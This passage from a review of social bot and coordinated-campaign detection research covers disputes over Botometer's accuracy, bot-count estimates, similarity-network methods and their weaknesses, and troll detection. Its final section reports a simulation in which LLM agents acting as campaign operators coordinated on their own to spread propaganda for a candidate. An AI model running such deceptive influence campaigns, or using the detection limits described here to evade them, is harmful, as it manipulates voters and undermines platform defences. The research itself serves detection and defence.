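The rate among very busy accounts could have been much higher, however. Inactivity, a main cause of error among the party followers, cannot explain errors among the 50,000 most active accounts in an election discussion. But Varol and colleagues found that their detector also flagged some unusually active humans, and many of the falsely flagged users in the mask study were described as "hyper-active tweeters". Measuring the rate would have required a hand-labelled sample of the 2016 accounts.

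### The replies

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, answer the critics. Two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, work on Botometer. They make three main objections to Gallwitz and Kreil's paper:

- **Definitions.** Botometer's developers count any partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil looked for accounts that pose as people in order to manipulate opinion. They labelled accounts as human even when apps posted on the owner's behalf.
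- **Test accounts.** Social media teams often run politicians' accounts, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary users.
- **Scope.** Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing one detector. Other methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

The objection about scope is sound. The objection about test accounts applies to the Congress result but not to the hand checks, which sampled accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary use. Differing definitions of "bot" explain some of the party-follower result, where about eight of the 109 accounts had posted through games or other platforms. Gallwitz and Kreil found no automation of any kind in 116 of the 121 accounts in the vaccine sample, so definitions explain almost none of that result.

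The two sides are closer on practice than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues recommend checking a subset of a detector's labels by hand in every study. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label a batch of their own accounts and use the results to choose a score threshold, or at least to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. They warn that a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance that the account is a bot.

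Their own example shows why the threshold matters. They collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple's shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 the reverse was true.

Even the tutorial misstates the central distinction between the false-positive rate, which is the share of humans who are flagged, and the share of flagged accounts that are human. It describes a threshold above which 10 percent of accounts are human and calls this a false-positive rate of 10 percent. In the vaccine study, the false-positive rate was under 4 percent, but about 96 percent of flagged accounts were human.

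### Automation in known operations

Gallwitz and Kreil also wrote that they had "yet to see a single credible example" of a malicious social bot. Newer evidence makes that position hard to defend. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) studied accounts from 43 information operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. Twitter's archives of these accounts recorded which app had sent each tweet, so the researchers did not have to infer automation from behaviour alone.

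The researchers found 48 apps with names such as "erased138961" that operations linked to a dozen countries had used, often at the same time. They suggest that a company was renting out automated posting. In material from Russia's Internet Research Agency, 12 accounts used five custom apps and only retweeted. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts mixed stories from real newspapers with posts from fake local news outlets such as "TodayPittsburgh".

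This is strong evidence that operators used software to run deceptive accounts, but it does not support any particular bot count, because Pote and colleagues did not test Botometer or estimate what share of the accounts was automated. Using an outside app does not prove automation, since people also write posts by hand in such apps.

The line between human and automated accounts can be blurred. Researchers created a test account and connected it to an online game, which then used the account to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying the user. Many people who played such games would have had partly automated accounts without knowing it.

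### How the counts entered policy debates

The 9 to 15 percent estimate reached the public as a stronger claim than the paper had made. In March 2017, USC Viterbi's *Twitter Bot Analysis Receives Wide Media Coverage* (2017) credited the paper with the claim that as many as 48 million of Twitter's monthly users were probably bots, and reported that more than 60 news outlets had covered the story in three days. The paper gives only percentages, and only for active English-language accounts. The 48 million figure comes from applying 15 percent to all of Twitter's roughly 320 million monthly users, including those who rarely or never posted. Twitter had told US regulators in 2014 that 5 to 8.5 percent of its users were bots.

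Twitter (2020) criticised Botometer by name in a blog post and called its approach "extremely limited". It argued that outsiders see only public information, and that features such as a missing photo or a username full of digits are common among real people, including dissidents who need to hide their identities. It also argued that someone who tweets 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may just be a football fan.

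More broadly, Twitter argued that platforms should judge accounts by what they do rather than by whether they are automated, because some bots are useful or amusing and people can manipulate a discussion by hand. It opposed labeling bots for the same reasons and because mistakes would harm real users. The argument for judging behavior is good, and many bot researchers have since moved in that direction. But Twitter's post described Botometer as if it relied mainly on profile details and posting volume, and left out its timing and network features. Twitter also had the internal data needed to measure Botometer's errors but did not publish a measurement. The post responds to a tool that Ferrara helped create but does not mention the USC election studies.

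California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law applies to whoever uses the bot and does not require platforms to find or label bots. It does not depend on how many bots there are. Gallwitz and Kreil describe the law and a 2020 German media treaty as responses to the supposed danger of social bots, but they do not connect either to the USC work. The California law came after the 2016 study and its publicity, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced it.

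There is also little evidence that the USC counts influenced official inquiries. Cresci and colleagues write that research on social bots informed investigations by the US Congress and a UK parliamentary committee, as well as the EU's 2018 and 2022 codes of practice on disinformation. They do not say which studies these bodies used, so their statement is evidence that the field as a whole had influence, not that the USC counts did.

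After agreeing to buy Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk tried to withdraw, arguing that the company had misled investors about fake accounts. Twitter estimated that these made up 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", the people and organisations who logged in on a given day. In *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, Varol (2022) compared this with the 9 to 15 percent estimate, of which he had been the lead author, and explained that the two figures cover different populations. Twitter's includes people who only read, while the academic estimate covers only accounts that post often. Both could be correct, because if a third of daily users posted often and 15 percent of those were bots, with none among the rest, bots would make up 5 percent of all daily users.

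Varol also showed how much the estimated share of bots depends on the treatment of deleted accounts. Using a lighter version of Botometer on tweets from the summer of 2021, he estimated that 8.6 percent of the accounts that still existed a year later were probably bots. When he scored all the accounts from their profiles at the time of the tweets, the share was 16.5 percent, and when he assumed that every deleted account had been a bot, it was about 20 percent. He took these results as support for the 2017 range, but both sets of estimates come from the same family of detectors and would share many of its errors.

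Musk's countersuit in August 2022 used Botometer to produce an estimate of false accounts far higher than Twitter's own estimate. Twitter's lawyers replied that the tool had earlier rated Musk's own account as very likely to be a bot. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, before any court had ruled on either estimate.

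## How the group detects coordinated campaigns

The ISI group now looks for coordinated accounts, whose actions are more alike than those of independent users would be, whether or not software runs them. It moved away from asking whether each account is automated because a bot score describes only one account at a time. Such a score cannot show that a hundred accounts belong to the same campaign, and it misses campaigns that people run by hand. The change is in line with Twitter's own argument for judging behaviour.

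### Accounts that came back for the French election

*Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (Ferrara, 2017) still counted bots but was an early sign of the change. It examined MacronLeaks, a campaign that spread leaked documents and false allegations about Emmanuel Macron just before the French presidential vote of 7 May 2017. Ferrara collected nearly 350,000 tweets from 99,378 accounts and classed 18,324 of them, or 18 percent, as bots.

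Because Botometer was too slow and could not score removed accounts, Ferrara trained a simpler detector on ten facts about each account, such as its number of followers. It was 92 percent accurate on labelled accounts from earlier research, but its error rate among people tweeting about Macron is unknown. He checked the 15 most active flagged accounts by hand. Twitter had suspended or restricted nine of them, and the owners had deleted four. He counted all 13 as correctly identified bots, although human users' accounts can also be suspended, restricted or deleted.

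Some accounts opened in early November 2016, supported the American far right for about a week, went silent after the US election and returned in May 2017 to promote MacronLeaks. Ferrara later put their number at "several hundreds". He suggested that a black market might exist for reusable political bots.

The data fit that idea but do not establish it, and Ferrara did not identify a seller, buyer or owner of the accounts. Most of the campaign's audience was American, and the most common words in the users' profiles were "MAGA" and "Trump". Trump supporters who tweeted only around big political events would have left the same gap in activity. Testing the idea would require checking how many accounts classed as human had that gap.

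### Building a similarity network

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues set out the method behind the group's later work. They assume that the activity of independent users overlaps little, so unusual overlap suggests coordination. They compare accounts on five kinds of behaviour: retweeting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, quickly retweeting the same users, and posting similar text.

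For links, the method lists what each account has shared and gives rare links more weight, because two strangers may easily share the same front-page story but seldom the same obscure blog post. The usual weight is the number of times the account shared the link, multiplied by log(total accounts / accounts that shared the link). With 10,000 accounts and base-ten logarithms, a link that 1,000 accounts shared once each has a weight of 1, and a link that only ten accounts shared once each has a weight of 3.

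The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of link i for the two accounts, then

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if their weighted lists are proportional. Suppose two accounts have each shared ten links, eight of them in common. Without weighting, their similarity is 8/10, or 0.8, but weighting makes it depend on which links they have in common.

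| Case | Weight of the eight common links | Weight of the other links | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Common links are popular, the others rare | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Common links are rare, the others popular | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |

Comparing every pair of accounts produces a similarity network, in which the links are stronger between accounts that are more alike. Earlier methods kept only the strongest links and treated the accounts still connected as coordinated. Luceri and colleagues found it more accurate to look for accounts that resemble many others. They used eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if its neighbours also have high scores. A member of a hundred-account campaign therefore scores higher than either of two friends who share all the same articles, even if the member's links are weak and the friends' link is very strong.

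Finally, the researchers combined the five networks by connecting two accounts if any of the networks connected them. This helps because campaigns use different tactics. The link-sharing network included 94 percent of the accounts in Russian operations but only 44 percent of those in a Cuban one. The combined network included 84 to 97 percent of the accounts from each country.

### Accuracy on known operations

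Luceri and colleagues tested the method on 9,663 accounts that Twitter had removed and attributed to information operations, which are organised efforts to manipulate public opinion through deceptive accounts or content. The operations were linked to China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. The researchers compared these accounts with those of 158,822 ordinary users who had used the same hashtags in the same periods.

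Keeping only the strongest links, with the cut-offs from earlier studies, worked little better than guessing. The average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the behaviour, and rose to between 0.52 and 0.72 with the best cut-offs. Detection based on centrality in the combined network reached an AUC of 0.83.

A second version of the method learns from labelled examples. It converts each account's position in the network into 128 numbers and trains a random forest on them. When the researchers pooled the data from all the countries, 95 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation (precision), and it found 70 percent of the operations' accounts (recall).

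These results would probably be worse on a live platform. About one in 17 test accounts belonged to an operation. If only one in 1,000 did and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the flagged accounts would be ordinary users.

The test data may also have made the task easier. Twitter's archive contains every tweet that the operations' accounts posted, while the comparison set has at most 100 tweets per user. An account with a longer record has more chances to match others. Luceri and colleagues also caution that nobody outside Twitter knows how it identified the operations. If Twitter looked for accounts that behaved alike, the test partly measures agreement with Twitter's method.

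### Similar behaviour without a campaign

A similarity network measures how alike accounts are, but not whether they are deceptive or whether anyone directed them. Fans promoting a singer's new single and activists who agree on a hashtag also act alike. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) points out that protests and boycotts involve coordination too. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) found that its classifier performed worse when it encountered legitimate communities or operations that were not in its training data.

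Comparison with ordinary users can expose false alarms, as the group found when it re-tested a claim that governments coordinate their operations with one another. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had reported strategic interaction among operations from thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked whether such contact was unusual. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspicion score for its contact with another state's operation:

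score = (c / a) × (c / p)

Here c is the number of times the account retweeted the operation, a is the account's total number of retweets, and p is the number of original posts by the operation. To score replies, the researchers counted replies instead of retweets. An account that made 20 retweets, five of them from an operation with 100 posts, scores 0.0125. If the account had made 1,000 retweets, still with five from the operation, and the operation had 10,000 posts, it would score 0.0000025.

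Pantè and colleagues then tested whether accounts in the operations scored higher than ordinary users discussing the same topics, and made similar comparisons for shared links, hashtags, retweets and text. None of the 197 tests was statistically significant. Egypt and the UAE had seemed closely connected to Qatar, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so the contact was no more than expected from ordinary users. Cooperation would have been surprising anyway, because the Egyptian and Emirati operations mainly targeted Iran and Qatar.

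The result also weakens Luceri and colleagues' suggestion in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* that clusters on a map of accounts could reflect collaboration between states. It does not rule out such collaboration, because the test could miss it in very small operations, such as those for Qatar (29 accounts) and Bangladesh (11). Hashtags are also an imperfect way to find comparable ordinary users.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, address a more general problem: how large and how synchronised a group must be before anyone can detect it. They score each pair of accounts by how close in time the two act on the same items. Under independent behaviour, the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let μ be the average score within a coordinated group of k accounts, out of n accounts in total. For fairly small groups, the fast methods they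 analyse work only if

μ > √n / (k − 1)

In a population of 10,000, detecting a group of 100 requires a μ of about 1, and detecting a group of 50 requires about 2. For the group of 100, no method can reliably detect coordination if μ is below about 0.3, regardless of computing power.

The value of μ depends on what the analyst considers normal. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions of normal on 26 known operations and seven kinds of behaviour. When they assumed that independent users act at random times throughout the period, 84 percent of the resulting networks fell in the range where detection should be easy. When they allowed for the rush of attention that follows a viral post, only 36 percent did. The second assumption makes analysts less likely to mistake an innocent crowd for a campaign, but it can also make them miss real coordination.

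They also found groups that were denser than expected by chance in nearly every network, even where those groups had little to do with the known operation. A dense cluster alone is therefore poor evidence of a campaign.

### The 34 accounts in the 2024 election

*Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) applied the group's method to the 2024 US election. The researchers gathered 17.8 million posts by 2.7 million accounts on X from May to July. They used the May posts to build a link-sharing network of about 2,000 accounts, then kept the 34 accounts above the 99th percentile for centrality.

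A percentile cut-off returns the most central accounts whether or not there is a campaign. The researchers then found stronger evidence when they read the profiles and followed the links. Fifteen accounts had the same sentence in their profiles, with the same spelling mistake: "Are you tired of fake news? clik on the link below". Several had near-identical pictures or listed the same hashtags in the same order. The accounts promoted six mock news sites, four of which were copies of one another. Two accounts advertised a YouTube channel whose logo also appeared on the copied sites. Three accounts separately posted the same old picture from Reddit, and four posted AI-generated images, some of which mocked Joe Biden or glorified Donald Trump.

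All this is hard to explain as the independent behaviour of like-minded voters. The study's evidence of wide reach is weaker. Minici and colleagues report that X users posted links to the sites about 5,600 times a day at first, and about 1,000 times a day after late June. At the higher rate, the sites would have taken eight days to overtake Fox News, the most shared news site in the dataset, which had 43,964 links. Yet none of them is among the ten most shared sites. Unless the two counts measure different things, at least one is wrong. The researchers also found only just over 500 accounts that had shared the sites by 1 July, and some may have belonged to the same campaign.

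The study does not identify who ran the accounts or establish whether software wrote or published the posts. The operator could have been a foreign government, an American political group or someone trying to make money from web traffic. In *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Lee quotes Luceri's warning that such activity could affect voting decisions, but the researchers measured sharing, not beliefs or votes. By 25 October 2024, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts.

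*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) extended the search to Facebook and Telegram. Links are useful for this because the same web address can appear on any platform. To choose cut-offs for link sharing, the researchers gradually raised the required similarity and centrality until the density of the least dense remaining group jumped. This gives the analyst less freedom than picking a number, but it relies on density, which Iannucci and colleagues found to be a poor guide. For similar text, Cinus and colleagues still used fixed cut-offs from earlier studies.

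The group found accounts on X and Telegram that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media, and called this evidence of "potential foreign interference". People who sympathise with Russia also share its media, so this pattern alone doesn't prove interference.

### Recognising trolls by what they do

Comparing accounts requires data on many of them. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), working in Switzerland and Australia, try to recognise a troll from its own actions alone. They build on Luceri's earlier research, which modelled Russian trolls on Twitter as decision-makers. Without using what a user writes, their method learns how the user tends to act in each situation, such as whether they start a new discussion, comment on someone else's post or wait for a reply.

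The researchers tested their troll-detection method on 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The best version scored 94.9 percent on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight. A method that analysed the text scored 91.2 percent. With only three actions per account, a simpler behavioural version scored 91.4 percent and the text method 74.2 percent. Most trolls started discussions or commented directly on posts, and few replied to other people's comments.

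The method can find accounts that behave like known trolls, but it can't identify who runs a new campaign. The researchers knew who ran the 99 accounts only because Reddit had told them. Three of those accounts consistently looked ordinary. In a simulation of hijacked accounts, the method lost its advantage over text analysis when the first half of an account's history came from an ordinary user. A campaign that bought established accounts might therefore be harder to catch.

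### Campaigns run by LLM agents

Coordinated campaigns may no longer need people to plan them. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which every user was an LLM agent, a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do and write. Ten agents acted as campaign operators and were told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from 2020. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

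The researchers compared three levels of organisation. At the first level, each operator received only the goal. At the second, it was also told which agents were its teammates. At the third, the operators reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times, with 50 rounds per run.

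| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of the network among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of the posts operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

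Knowing who their teammates were made the operators support one another about as much as joint planning did. One agent's stated reason to re-share a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Knowing teammates produced less than half of the total increase in how similar the operators' re-shares were and in how often original posts contained the hashtag, and planning produced the rest. Neither knowing teammates nor planning together made the operators' audience more diverse.

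Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. Luceri told Ballon that the threat was "already technically possible". The simulation supports this as far as coordination is concerned, because once people had set the goal and chosen the team, the agents worked out how to help one another without further direction.

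The simulation had no human users, so it does not show how such a campaign would affect people. More than 80 percent of the sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag after exposure to ten or fewer operator posts, but these agents were language models simulating voters. The operators also did not have to get past a real platform's defences. According to Ballon, Luceri cautioned that the study was only a simulation.

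The researchers advise platforms to look for accounts that repeatedly share the same content and quickly reinforce one another, even if each post seems genuine. In the simulation, operators' re-shares were about three times as similar to one another as those of ordinary agents, so a similarity network might have detected them. Orlando and colleagues did not test operators that varied their behaviour to avoid detection.
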